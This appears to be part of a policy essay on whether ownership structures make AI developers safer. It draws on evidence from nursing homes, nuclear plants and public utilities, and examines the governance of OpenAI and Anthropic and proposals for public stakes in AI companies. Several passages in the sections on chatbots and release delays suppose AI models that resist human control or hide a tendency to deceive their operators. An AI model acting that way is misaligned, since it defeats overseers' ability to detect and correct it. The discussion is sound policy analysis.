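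The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about capitalism. Every home it compared was already trying to make a profit, so it shows the effect of a more intense and impatient profit motive, not of the profit motive itself. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) reports that earlier research generally found worse care in for-profit homes than in nonprofit ones. That fits the critics' case, but the comparison is harder to interpret because nonprofit homes differ from the others in more than their owners' motives.

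### Nuclear power plants

When American states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices, but the new owners had to sell at market prices. Some policymakers feared that these owners would neglect safety to save money.

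*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after nuclear reactors were sold. The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that were not. This removes the effect of anything that affected all reactors equally, such as a new federal safety rule.

The sold plants had fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that signal a malfunction, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation doses for workers. They also generated more electricity. Each estimate is imprecise because such events are rare.

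Hausman attributes the result to how much money an owner loses when an accident shuts down a reactor. A finished reactor is cheap to run, so in a competitive market each day of shutdown forfeits a large profit. A utility whose regulated prices covered its costs had less to lose, so the new owners had a stronger financial reason to maintain their plants well.

The size of the improvement is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was indistinguishable from chance when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms in the same journal. A cautious conclusion might be that the sales did no visible harm to everyday safety, though they may not have improved it.

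Researchers could also measure only everyday safety. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small failures are less likely to have a catastrophe, but no data can confirm this. The explanation depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might profit by keeping a faulty reactor running. Because an owner's liability for a disaster is limited, even a very large profit motive gives it too little reason to prevent one. An owner that expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs because it has few future profits to protect.

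Most of the utilities that sold reactors also had shareholders, so the nuclear study, like the nursing-home study, compares a stronger profit incentive with a weaker one. The stronger incentive was associated with more deaths in nursing homes, but with no increase in reactor malfunctions and possibly a decrease.

### When the government owns the polluter

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared publicly and privately owned facilities. They used federal records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals subject to the Clean Air Act, and from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 larger water utilities subject to the Safe Drinking Water Act. They controlled for differences between states and years, facility size, past violations and the poverty of the surrounding area.

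| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Clearly more than chance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power plants and hospitals breaking air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| The same, high-priority violations only | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water utilities' health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utilities' monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Air violators receiving any punitive measure | 1% less likely | No |
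| Air violators receiving a fine | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Water violators facing formal enforcement | 3% less likely | No |

These percentages make small differences look large. In a typical year, about 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. A public water utility committed about one extra health violation every fifty years. The gap was larger for monitoring violations, at one extra every five or six years. These are failures to take samples, test them properly or report the results, and they depend more on management than on the quality of the local river.

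The pattern also weakened when Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large facility in the air-pollution records, and they could no longer distinguish it from chance. Wallsten and Kosec (2008) had concluded that public and private water systems differed little in compliance. Konisky and Teodoro reply that those results broadly agree with theirs after accounting for the different methods.

Teodoro and Konisky think politics explains the gap between public and private utilities. A private utility can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public one may need elected officials to approve higher charges. Fines also work differently, because a fine on a city's waterworks takes money from the residents the law is supposed to protect. In *Environmental Regulation* (2015), a summary for policymakers, they point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly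 threaten to put the US Navy out of business.

A public body can also ask politicians to change the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, wanted to build the Tellico Dam despite laws protecting the environment and endangered species. It lost a series of court and administrative decisions, and then Congress exempted the dam. Wilson and Rachal had warned in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible."

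Even so, privatisation is not the obvious remedy. Konisky cautioned in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* that it can reduce accountability and encourage overspending on infrastructure. Public agencies might do just as well if they had more money for compliance and faced stricter enforcement.

The American government's worst pollution came from its nuclear weapons programme. Davies and Probst (2001), in *Regulating Government*, judged that the contamination at former weapons sites exceeded any other hazardous waste problem in the country in risk, size and cost. At Hanford in Washington State, 177 underground tanks hold about 55 million gallons of radioactive waste, according to Legis1. The congressional auditor GAO (2026) reported in July that the US Department of Energy expects to spend more than half a trillion dollars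 to finish cleaning up its sites.

No private company produced plutonium for bombs on its own account, so the weapons sites cannot be compared with privately owned ones. Private contractors also ran many of the sites, but the government decided how much plutonium to make and how fast. It did so in secret, in a race with the Soviet Union. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both directed production and supervised its safety. Nobody outside the programme could easily see the leaks, and an official who insisted on delay would have been obstructing the agency's main purpose.

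### When ownership matters

The owner's motives matter most when nothing else restrains the owner. A malfunction can shut down a nuclear plant and cost its owner money, so even an owner who cares only about profit tries to prevent it. The government pays a nursing home the same daily rate whether an assistant spends ten minutes with a patient or five. A caring owner might still pay for the ten minutes, but an owner with large debts has a strong reason not to.

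Publishing information about quality doesn't help unless someone acts on it. The US government publishes star ratings for nursing homes, but research that Gupta and colleagues cite found that families respond to them weakly or not at all. A regulator can sometimes act for customers who can't, provided it can measure the problem, impose a large enough penalty to matter, and resist pressure from the owner, which is harder when the owner is another part of the government.

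Public ownership is therefore most likely to improve safety when the harm falls on people who cannot make the owner pay for it, customers and inspectors struggle to detect the harm, and someone independent still supervises the public owner. Without that supervision, a public owner may neglect safety for other goals, such as keeping water charges low or building more bombs.

### Chatbots, misuse and loss of control

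A business that buys a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries can test it, count the complaints and switch developers. Hart and colleagues' argument about competition fits this case well, and there is little reason to expect a public owner to produce a more accurate one. The argument fits poorly where users like what harms them, as with flattery, or can't see what they are losing. For example, if a developer halved the number of staff who review conversations with suicidal users, most subscribers would never notice.

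That sort of cut resembles the reduction in nursing assistants' hours. The nursing-home evidence suggests that owners who need money soon are more likely to make such cuts than owners who can wait, even if both want a profit. Published safety scores might not prevent the cuts, since most people would probably choose a chatbot for its convenience, just as patients choose the nearest nursing home.

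Competition can make misuse worse, because some customers, such as fraudsters, prefer the developer with the weakest safeguards. But inspectors can test for some misuse by posing as criminals and counting how often a model helps them, and a regulator can set a maximum by rule. The owner's motives matter less as such rules cover more of the problem.

If a publicly owned developer behaved like the public water utilities, it might break such a rule a little more often than a private one. Fining it would only move money from one public account to another. For this problem, independent testing with real penalties looks more useful than a change of owner.

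The risk of losing control of AI is the strongest argument for weakening the profit motive. Customers can't see whether a model would resist human control under unusual conditions, and inspectors have no reliable way to measure it. An owner who skimps on this kind of safety saves money now and may never face the consequences. Cutting guards in the prison example likewise saves money and risks a riot, but nobody knows how much harm a loss of control over AI would cause.

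Yet the harm from the weapons programme was also hard to see, and the costs also came decades later. The state ignored both without a profit motive. Proposals for state ownership of AI companies, or for publicly built frontier models, would have to explain who could stop the state's own developer, and how that body would withstand an appeal to politicians like the one over the Tellico Dam.

The part of the nuclear result that looks most encouraging also doesn't apply to AI models. A malfunctioning reactor often stops producing electricity, so its owner loses money immediately. An AI model with a hidden tendency to deceive its operators can keep answering customers and earning fees. A regulator could recreate the nuclear incentive by taking suspect models offline, but it would first have to find the fault.

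Reactor owners also aren't racing one another. One plant's extra output doesn't put the others out of business, and no owner expects to win the whole electricity market by taking a risk. The new owners bought finished plants, so the study is about how well they ran an existing technology. In AI, the most dangerous decisions may be about what to build next, and none of these industries offers a good test of how ownership affects those decisions.

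Hausman's warning about plants near closure may apply better to AI. A developer that expects years of profit has something to lose from a scandal or a ban, but one that is running out of money, or expects a rival to overtake it within months, has much less to lose and may risk an early release.

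## Company forms meant to limit the pull of profit

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors choose the chief executive. A chief executive who gives up company income for safety can therefore lose the job to someone who won't. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to prevent this by putting people other than investors in charge of the board. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) consider this approach more promising than a statement of purpose because it determines who chooses the decision-makers.

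### Six forms

A nonprofit can charge for its work, but it must spend any surplus on its mission. It has no shares to sell, which makes it hard to raise billions of dollars for computers. Its board members usually choose their own successors. If it abandons its purpose, the state attorney general can take it to court.

OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019. Investors could receive profits only up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and the rest would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The multiple for the first investors was 100, so someone who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. Until the company came close to that point, an extra dollar of profit was worth as much to investors as in any other company, so the cap did little to reduce the everyday pressure to make a profit.

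In a public benefit corporation, shareholders still elect the board and receive the profits. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to weigh returns against the public purpose or the interests of the people the company affects. In a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, $2 million is about 24,000 shares. A fraud victim who owns no shares cannot sue the directors for failing to consider fraud.

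A purpose trust holds property for a goal instead of for named people. Its trustees can own a special share that lets them elect company directors but gives them no claim on the profits. Since no person is entitled to the trust's money, its founding document has to specify who may enforce the trust.

In a foundation-owned company, a charitable foundation holds most of the votes, though there may also be outside shareholders. Denmark has many such companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. The foundation spends its dividends on its charitable purposes or puts them back into the business.

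In a worker cooperative, the workers elect the board, with one vote each, and share the surplus. This shifts power from investors to workers, who also gain when sales rise. A cooperative of AI engineers would have much the same financial reason as shareholders to ignore losses to people outside the company, although its voting members would know which tests the company had skipped.

| Form | Who appoints the board | Who can sue over the mission | Who receives the surplus |
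| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit | Usually the existing board | The state attorney general | Nobody; it goes to the mission |
| Capped-profit company | The controlling nonprofit | The attorney general, through the nonprofit | Investors and staff up to the cap, then the nonprofit |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Shareholders |
| Company controlled by a purpose trust | The trustees, for the seats their share covers | Whoever the trust document names | Shareholders |
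| Foundation-owned company | Mainly the foundation | In Denmark, a state supervisor of foundations | The foundation and any other shareholders |
| Worker cooperative | The workers | The workers, as members | The workers |

Other groups could also choose directors. Customers elect the boards of credit unions, and farmers elect the boards of agricultural cooperatives. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that AI safety organisations could appoint some of an AI developer's directors.

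### Evidence from older companies

Foundation-owned companies have the best record. McDonnell and Rozenshtein, summarising the research, report that these companies generally perform about as well financially as similar companies, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. There are fewer studies of their social conduct, but those suggest that they do at least as well as other companies at creating benefits and avoiding harm. These results surprised many scholars of corporate governance, who expected managers to become wasteful when no shareholder could remove them.

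The results may not carry over to AI. A founder who leaves a company to a foundation has probably run it unusually from the start, so foundation ownership may not be the only cause of the results. A brewer can also pay for a new brewery out of profits, whereas OpenAI needs tens of billions of dollars a year from outsiders.

A foundation that controls a company can also use its power to push for more sales. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but 77% of the votes. In October 2025 the company's chair and six other independent directors agreed to leave after a dispute with the foundation, which thought they had reacted too slowly to competition in the American market for weight-loss drugs. The foundation wanted the company to compete harder, and it won the dispute, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit had lost one with its chief executive two years earlier.

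The case for benefit corporations is weaker. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that the status alone changes little, because it relies on a stated purpose, a duty to consider the public and some disclosure. A company could use all three as a pretext while pursuing profit. Their argument is about how the law works, and they cite no comparison of how benefit corporations and other companies behave. These light requirements make the status easy to adopt. It is also easy to drop. Elon Musk's AI company xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had given up the status by May 2024.

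Benefit corporation status offers directors some legal protection. Under Delaware law, directors of an ordinary company are supposed to put shareholders' returns ahead of safety when the two conflict, although courts give managers a lot of room to judge what will be profitable in the long run. Directors of a benefit corporation can say openly that they chose safety at shareholders' expense, though the law seldom requires them to make that choice.

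### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that hoped to fund itself through donations. Donations did not cover the cost of computing, so in 2019 it set up the capped-profit company under the nonprofit. Microsoft became the company's largest investor and main supplier of compute. Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, which could dismiss the chief executive without asking them.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and said that it would hire their colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Many of these employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and investors might have abandoned the deal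 if Altman did not return. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

The board had the legal authority to refuse to give way, but it might then have controlled a company with no researchers and an angry supplier. It had also explained itself so vaguely that employees had little reason to take its side. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. The episode shows that a board cannot easily remove a popular chief executive when the staff can leave for a rich company. It doesn't show whether a board could stop a dangerous release, since staff might well support that decision.

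A worker cooperative would presumably have brought Altman back even faster, because nearly all its voters had signed the letter.

By late 2024 OpenAI was planning to end its nonprofit's control of the business. It needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and California, where it was based, because that control was a charitable asset. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. In October it completed a restructuring that made the business a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares.

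The attorneys general set conditions for not opposing the plan. The foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company. When directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

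OpenAI gave up the cap on investors' returns but kept the nonprofit's control rights, which an outside party can enforce. From a safety standpoint, this may well be a good exchange, because the cap would have affected investors only after enormous success, while the committee can act before a particular release. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, also considers the conditions stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the foundation mostly handing out grants.

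Their weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Aprill said "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Two of the foundation's directors are more independent. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's meetings as a non-voting observer. Both have spent years researching AI safety.

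Private lawsuits have done less to protect the mission. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and donor, sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning the charitable purpose he had funded. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt the restructuring while the case continued, and OpenAI completed it seven months later. American law gives donors few rights to enforce a charity's purpose, and Musk also owned a competitor. Attorneys general have a much clearer right to sue, but they are politicians with limited staff, and their successors may care less about the matter.

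OpenAI has also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). New shares would shrink the foundation's 26% stake, but its right to appoint directors doesn't depend on the stake's size. A public sale would still add thousands of shareholders who are likely to object when the safety committee's decisions cost them money.

### Anthropic

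Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to adapt corporate governance to the challenges of very powerful AI. The trust has five seats for trustees, who may not have a financial interest in the company. It owns a single share, known as Class T, which has no economic value but lets the trust elect and remove four of the seven directors.

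The trustees elect their own successors and serve one-year terms. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four in office in October 2026: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the economist Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The founders helped select the first trustees, which might make them more loyal to the mission or less willing to oppose the founders. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

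The trustees' main power is to change the directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the share-sale filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic must warn them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The warning gives the trust time to act through the directors it elected.

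The trust's right to elect a majority of the board has little effect if the trust doesn't use it. One of the directors it had elected resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left six directors: three elected by the trust, one elected by investors, and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. If the six split evenly, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had the deciding vote. For about five months, then, the trust's directors made up only half the board.

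The founders' share, Class F, dates from the public share sale and carries 50.1% of the votes. Those votes also decide the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose, so investors lost the one seat they had filled. Public shareholders hold the other 49.9% and can't outvote the founders even if they all agree. Amazon and Google hold shares with no votes. According to Lichtenberg, new share issues cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%, and they would keep it even if they gave away 98% of their own shares.

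Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the share's votes. If no majority forms, the votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, so those shareholders in effect decide the outcome.

The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been left in their joint company for 90 days straight. Public shareholders would then elect the three directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would split into three groups with staggered three-year terms to keep outsiders from taking over quickly. The trust would still elect a majority of the board, because its share has no end date.

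It is less clear how someone could weaken the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority rises over time. The lawyers describe the stockholders' power as protection in case the trustees go wrong. Critics saw it as a way around the trust, a case that *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made long before the share sale.

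In October 2026, loops looked for such an override in the company's certificate of incorporation and found none. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock, so loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. After the filing appeared later that month, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees have their own class of shares for a few such matters.

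On that reading, Anthropic's founders and staff are a bigger threat to the trust's power than Amazon or Google. They could overrule the trust with a vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023 to reverse their board's decision to fire Sam Altman. This power would be a useful safeguard if the trustees went badly wrong. But colleagues and shareholding employees, the same groups that rallied behind Altman, could also use it to reinstate Dario Amodei if the trust's directors fired him for taking too many risks.

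### Who holds the real power

Sceptics of all these forms point out that developers depend on large investors and cloud companies. If a charter ever stopped a developer from earning these backers a return, they could fund a rival next time. Researchers could leave for wherever the money went, as OpenAI's nearly did. On this view, a protective structure lasts only as long as no one loses much by it, and the public would be wiser to treat every AI developer as an ordinary company.

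Anthropic's suppliers might exert this pressure without votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google could make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. The chip company Broadcom offers to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its chip rent at 9% interest. Broadcom would add the interest to the debt instead of collecting it in cash, so if Anthropic borrowed the full amount, it would owe another $3.8 billion after a year. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so it can be Anthropic's supplier, lender and part-owner at once.

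Competition is a separate problem for nonprofit developers. A nonprofit cannot attract staff with shares, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that even researchers who worry about AI want to work on the most advanced systems. A developer can respond by offering shares, raising more capital and releasing products faster, but this makes it more like the companies it meant to improve on. McDonnell and Rozenshtein saw this happening at OpenAI in 2024.

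Investors have accepted such a structure, although sceptics say they won't. Anthropic told buyers of its shares that their votes would generally decide nothing, yet they paid more than the expected range of $70 to $78 a share (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). Zinner estimates that Anthropic keeps about $117 billion from the public offering and a private sale. Google's purchase also reduced the further funding Anthropic could request from it from $20 billion to $10 billion, which is now small beside Anthropic's cash. Anthropic therefore has less to fear from a supplier that threatens to withhold money, although a threat to withhold chips would still be serious.

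Investors have long accepted founders whom they can't outvote. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, which can give founders extra votes, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. The extra votes probably didn't cause all of this difference, because successful founders can demand better terms.

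However, freedom from investors does not make a company cautious. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Google's parent company. All three could order their AI researchers to slow down and accept a lower share price. Founders with that power have mostly chosen to compete, so the 50.1% at Anthropic protects only what its founders want, whether or not they want caution.

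In a letter to investors, which Vonk summarises, Anthropic's founders set out some expensive aims. They promise to keep advertising out of their chatbot, Claude, and reserve the right to move more slowly for safety's sake, even if this weakens the company's competitive position. They cite a model that Anthropic at first held back from wide release because it was too good at cyberattacks. An ordinary company might have done the same to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity, so the example is only moderate evidence that the company's structure makes a difference. But a founder with 50.1% of the votes doesn't need to persuade shareholders that caution will be profitable.

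McDonnell and Rozenshtein propose that governments make such forms easier to sustain. A regulator could inspect well-governed developers less often or prefer them for public contracts. At the extreme, it could license only developers with an approved structure and appoint one or a few directors to each board. Within one country, the licensing rule would remove the advantage of rivals that answer only to shareholders. But the plan depends on the regulator knowing which structures work, and the regulator might supervise a dangerous company less closely because its charter looks reassuring. It would be safer to prefer well-governed developers for contracts but inspect them as often as any others.

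### A six-month delay

Suppose tests suggest that a finished model might be dangerous, and the company's safety staff ask for six months to find out. Two rivals are close behind and will not wait.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who first decides on the release | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal safety group | Executives; the prospectus has no clear rule that sends the question to the board |
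| Who can overrule them | The foundation's safety committee, or the board | The board |
| Who can replace directors who refuse to delay | The foundation, for all seats | The trust for four seats, the founders for three |
| Who outside can go to court | The attorneys general, to enforce their conditions | Shareholders with a large enough stake |

OpenAI has the stronger procedure, because a named committee with its own experts can stop a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic to defer to its board on such a decision. If Anthropic's executives decided against a delay, the release could happen before the trustees had time to learn of the decision, persuade their directors to intervene, and replace them if they refused.

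Anthropic could afford the delay more easily than OpenAI. If it cost each company a fifth of its revenue for two quarters, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would lose $6.8 billion, which it could cover from savings. OpenAI would lose $4 billion while investors were still hesitating over its latest funding round. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic's staff might be the first to object to a pause. If the shares fell by $20, employees' holdings would lose about $58 billion in value, or nearly $11 million for each current employee if current employees hold all the awards.

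Both companies are benefit corporations, so if a shareholder sued over the delay, the directors could point to the mission and would probably win. Members of the public who wanted the delay could not sue either company to get it. The legal form therefore helps directors who already want to wait much more than it helps outsiders who want to force them to wait.

Even directors who care only about the mission might vote against waiting, arguing that the world is safer if a careful company stays ahead of careless ones. An executive who cared only about revenue would also oppose waiting, and neither a trustee nor a judge could easily tell which motive decided the vote. The argument has some force when rivals won't slow down, because in Gan's model of the race one developer's restraint removes only a small part of the risk.

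A sensible vote would depend on the kind of danger. If the model is unusually good at breaking into computers and a rival will release an equally capable one in two months, waiting six months keeps the ability from criminals for only two. The board could use those two months to warn software makers, but the other four would achieve little. If the fault is specific to the model, such as a tendency to deceive its operators, the rival's release doesn't make it safer, and the full six-month delay could be justified.

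## Public stakes in AI companies and nationalisation

The charters of OpenAI and Anthropic let a charity, trustees or founders put safety ahead of profit, but they give the public no vote. Public ownership could change that, depending on whether it means a share of the profits, a share of the votes or full state control. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is sure to make money but might be dangerous. A government with non-voting shares would collect part of the profit but couldn't block the release. With enough votes, it could help stop the release, and if it owned the whole company, it could cancel the release and tell the company to build something else.

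| What the public gets | What it changes | What it leaves to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A share of the money | Who gets richer if AI succeeds | Which models to build and when to release them |
| A share of the votes | Who sits on the board, and decisions that reach the board or the shareholders | Anything executives can decide alone |
| Full state control | What the company builds, how fast, for whom and at what price | What rival developers do |

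In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, but it has little power there because it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% in a broad rally for chip stocks, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. At US Steel the government holds a "golden share", a single share that gives it a veto over certain decisions but no claim on profits. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the government can use it to block the closure of production plants.

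### Half of every large AI company

US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that holds shares or other assets for the public. The bill would fill one by making AI companies pay a one-time tax in newly issued stock, enough to give the public half of each company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a free-market think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. It would have to issue 100 more and give them all to the fund, so an investor who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

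The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue. The bill defines AI broadly enough to include data centres, the chips inside them, advanced robots and any model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from AI. Google would presumably have to spin off its AI work and could no longer fund it with profits from search advertising. Read literally, the bill might also force Amazon and Google to give up their shares in Anthropic, because it bars firms in other businesses from holding an AI company.

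A clause about later share sales might slow AI more than the original tax. Whenever a company issued new shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund the same number free. Suppose a company worth $1,000 billion sells $20 billion of new shares. Its value rises to $1,020 billion, and the fund's half rises from $500 billion to $510 billion. The fund paid nothing, so its gain came from the existing private owners. They would break even only if the company turned each new dollar into two dollars of value. This would be very expensive for OpenAI, which depends on outside money, but a company that could fund its growth from its own profits would avoid the cost.

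An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. Besides the chair and vice-chair, the commission would have one seat each for labour, fund management, AI expertise, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four members could belong to the same party, none could own AI shares, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

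The commission would cast the fund's votes and fill as many board seats as those votes allowed. Its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even if that lowered shareholders' returns. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office says the commission would block decisions that hurt the American people.

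With exactly half the votes, the commission's directors could block a motion but not pass one. They could therefore veto a merger, but a product launch usually goes ahead unless somebody stops it, so delaying one would require the support of at least one other director. The bill makes that support easier to get, because shareholders couldn't sue the board for choosing safety over profit.

The bill is also vague about unusual share structures. It would give the Treasury half of every class of stock, but Anthropic has one special share for its founders and another for its trust. The company would apparently have to issue a duplicate of each to the Treasury, and the bill doesn't specify how the Treasury and the existing holder would divide the power to elect directors.

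The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Unless it passes, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though Sanders or someone else could reintroduce it.

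### Finding the cash

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, and the bill provides for spending 5% of its value each year. That comes to $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 for each of about 340 million Americans, which is enough for the promised payment of more than $1,000. But the payments would leave nothing for the health care, education and housing that the same money is supposed to help pay for.

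Roll Call reports that Sanders told reporters the fund's cash would come from company dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for it to receive $350 billion. At the $1.25 trillion valuation it has been seeking, OpenAI would have to pay $62.5 billion of this, which is more than its annual revenue at the latest quarter's rate.

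In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, raises the same problem. A government whose companies pay no dividends must sell shares to raise money, which uses up its stake. It could instead use its power over the companies to force them to pay dividends. But a commission that needed cash for 340 million people would have much the same reason as any other shareholder to want products released early.

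The bill's official summary says that if AI companies lose value, the companies will bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but a household that had come to rely on $1,030 a year per person would still feel the loss.

### Smaller stakes

Sam Altman told Sanders that he too wanted the public to own shares in AI companies, but that he couldn't support 50%, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had proposed a "public wealth fund" in a policy paper earlier in the year. In July the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, a story carried in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026).

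Private investors then valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. A 5% stake would be worth about $42.5 billion, or $125 for each American. If a fund paid out 5% of its value each year, as Sanders proposes, each person would receive about $6 a year.

The offer could benefit OpenAI a lot, even though six dollars a year wouldn't compensate anyone for losing a job. When the Financial Times published its report, the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the plan looked like a political move to win favour with the administration. OpenAI wanted the other large developers to hand over similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would.

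President Trump likes the general idea of public stakes in AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that he was discussing voluntary stakes, while Sanders wants a compulsory one, but that he said the two men had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics. His administration has taken stakes in more than 20 companies since 2025, though mostly in industries such as chips, steel and minerals, according to *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026).

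A deal with AI companies would be harder to arrange than the Intel deal, which used an existing law on chip subsidies. Axios thinks it would probably need an act of Congress. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but DeHaven, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, points out that an executive order can't create one. In late August 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) still treated the fund as something Trump wanted. The talks with OpenAI don't seem to have produced a deal since.

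The legal idea behind the Sanders bill comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, a paper by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz. They propose a one-time tax paid in shares but don't want the government to have a controlling interest. They prefer shares to cash partly because a tax on profits collects nothing from a company that is still losing money. They want the tax to be large enough to give the public a voice and compensate displaced workers and the creators of training data, but small enough not to drive private investors away. They leave the exact rate to politicians.

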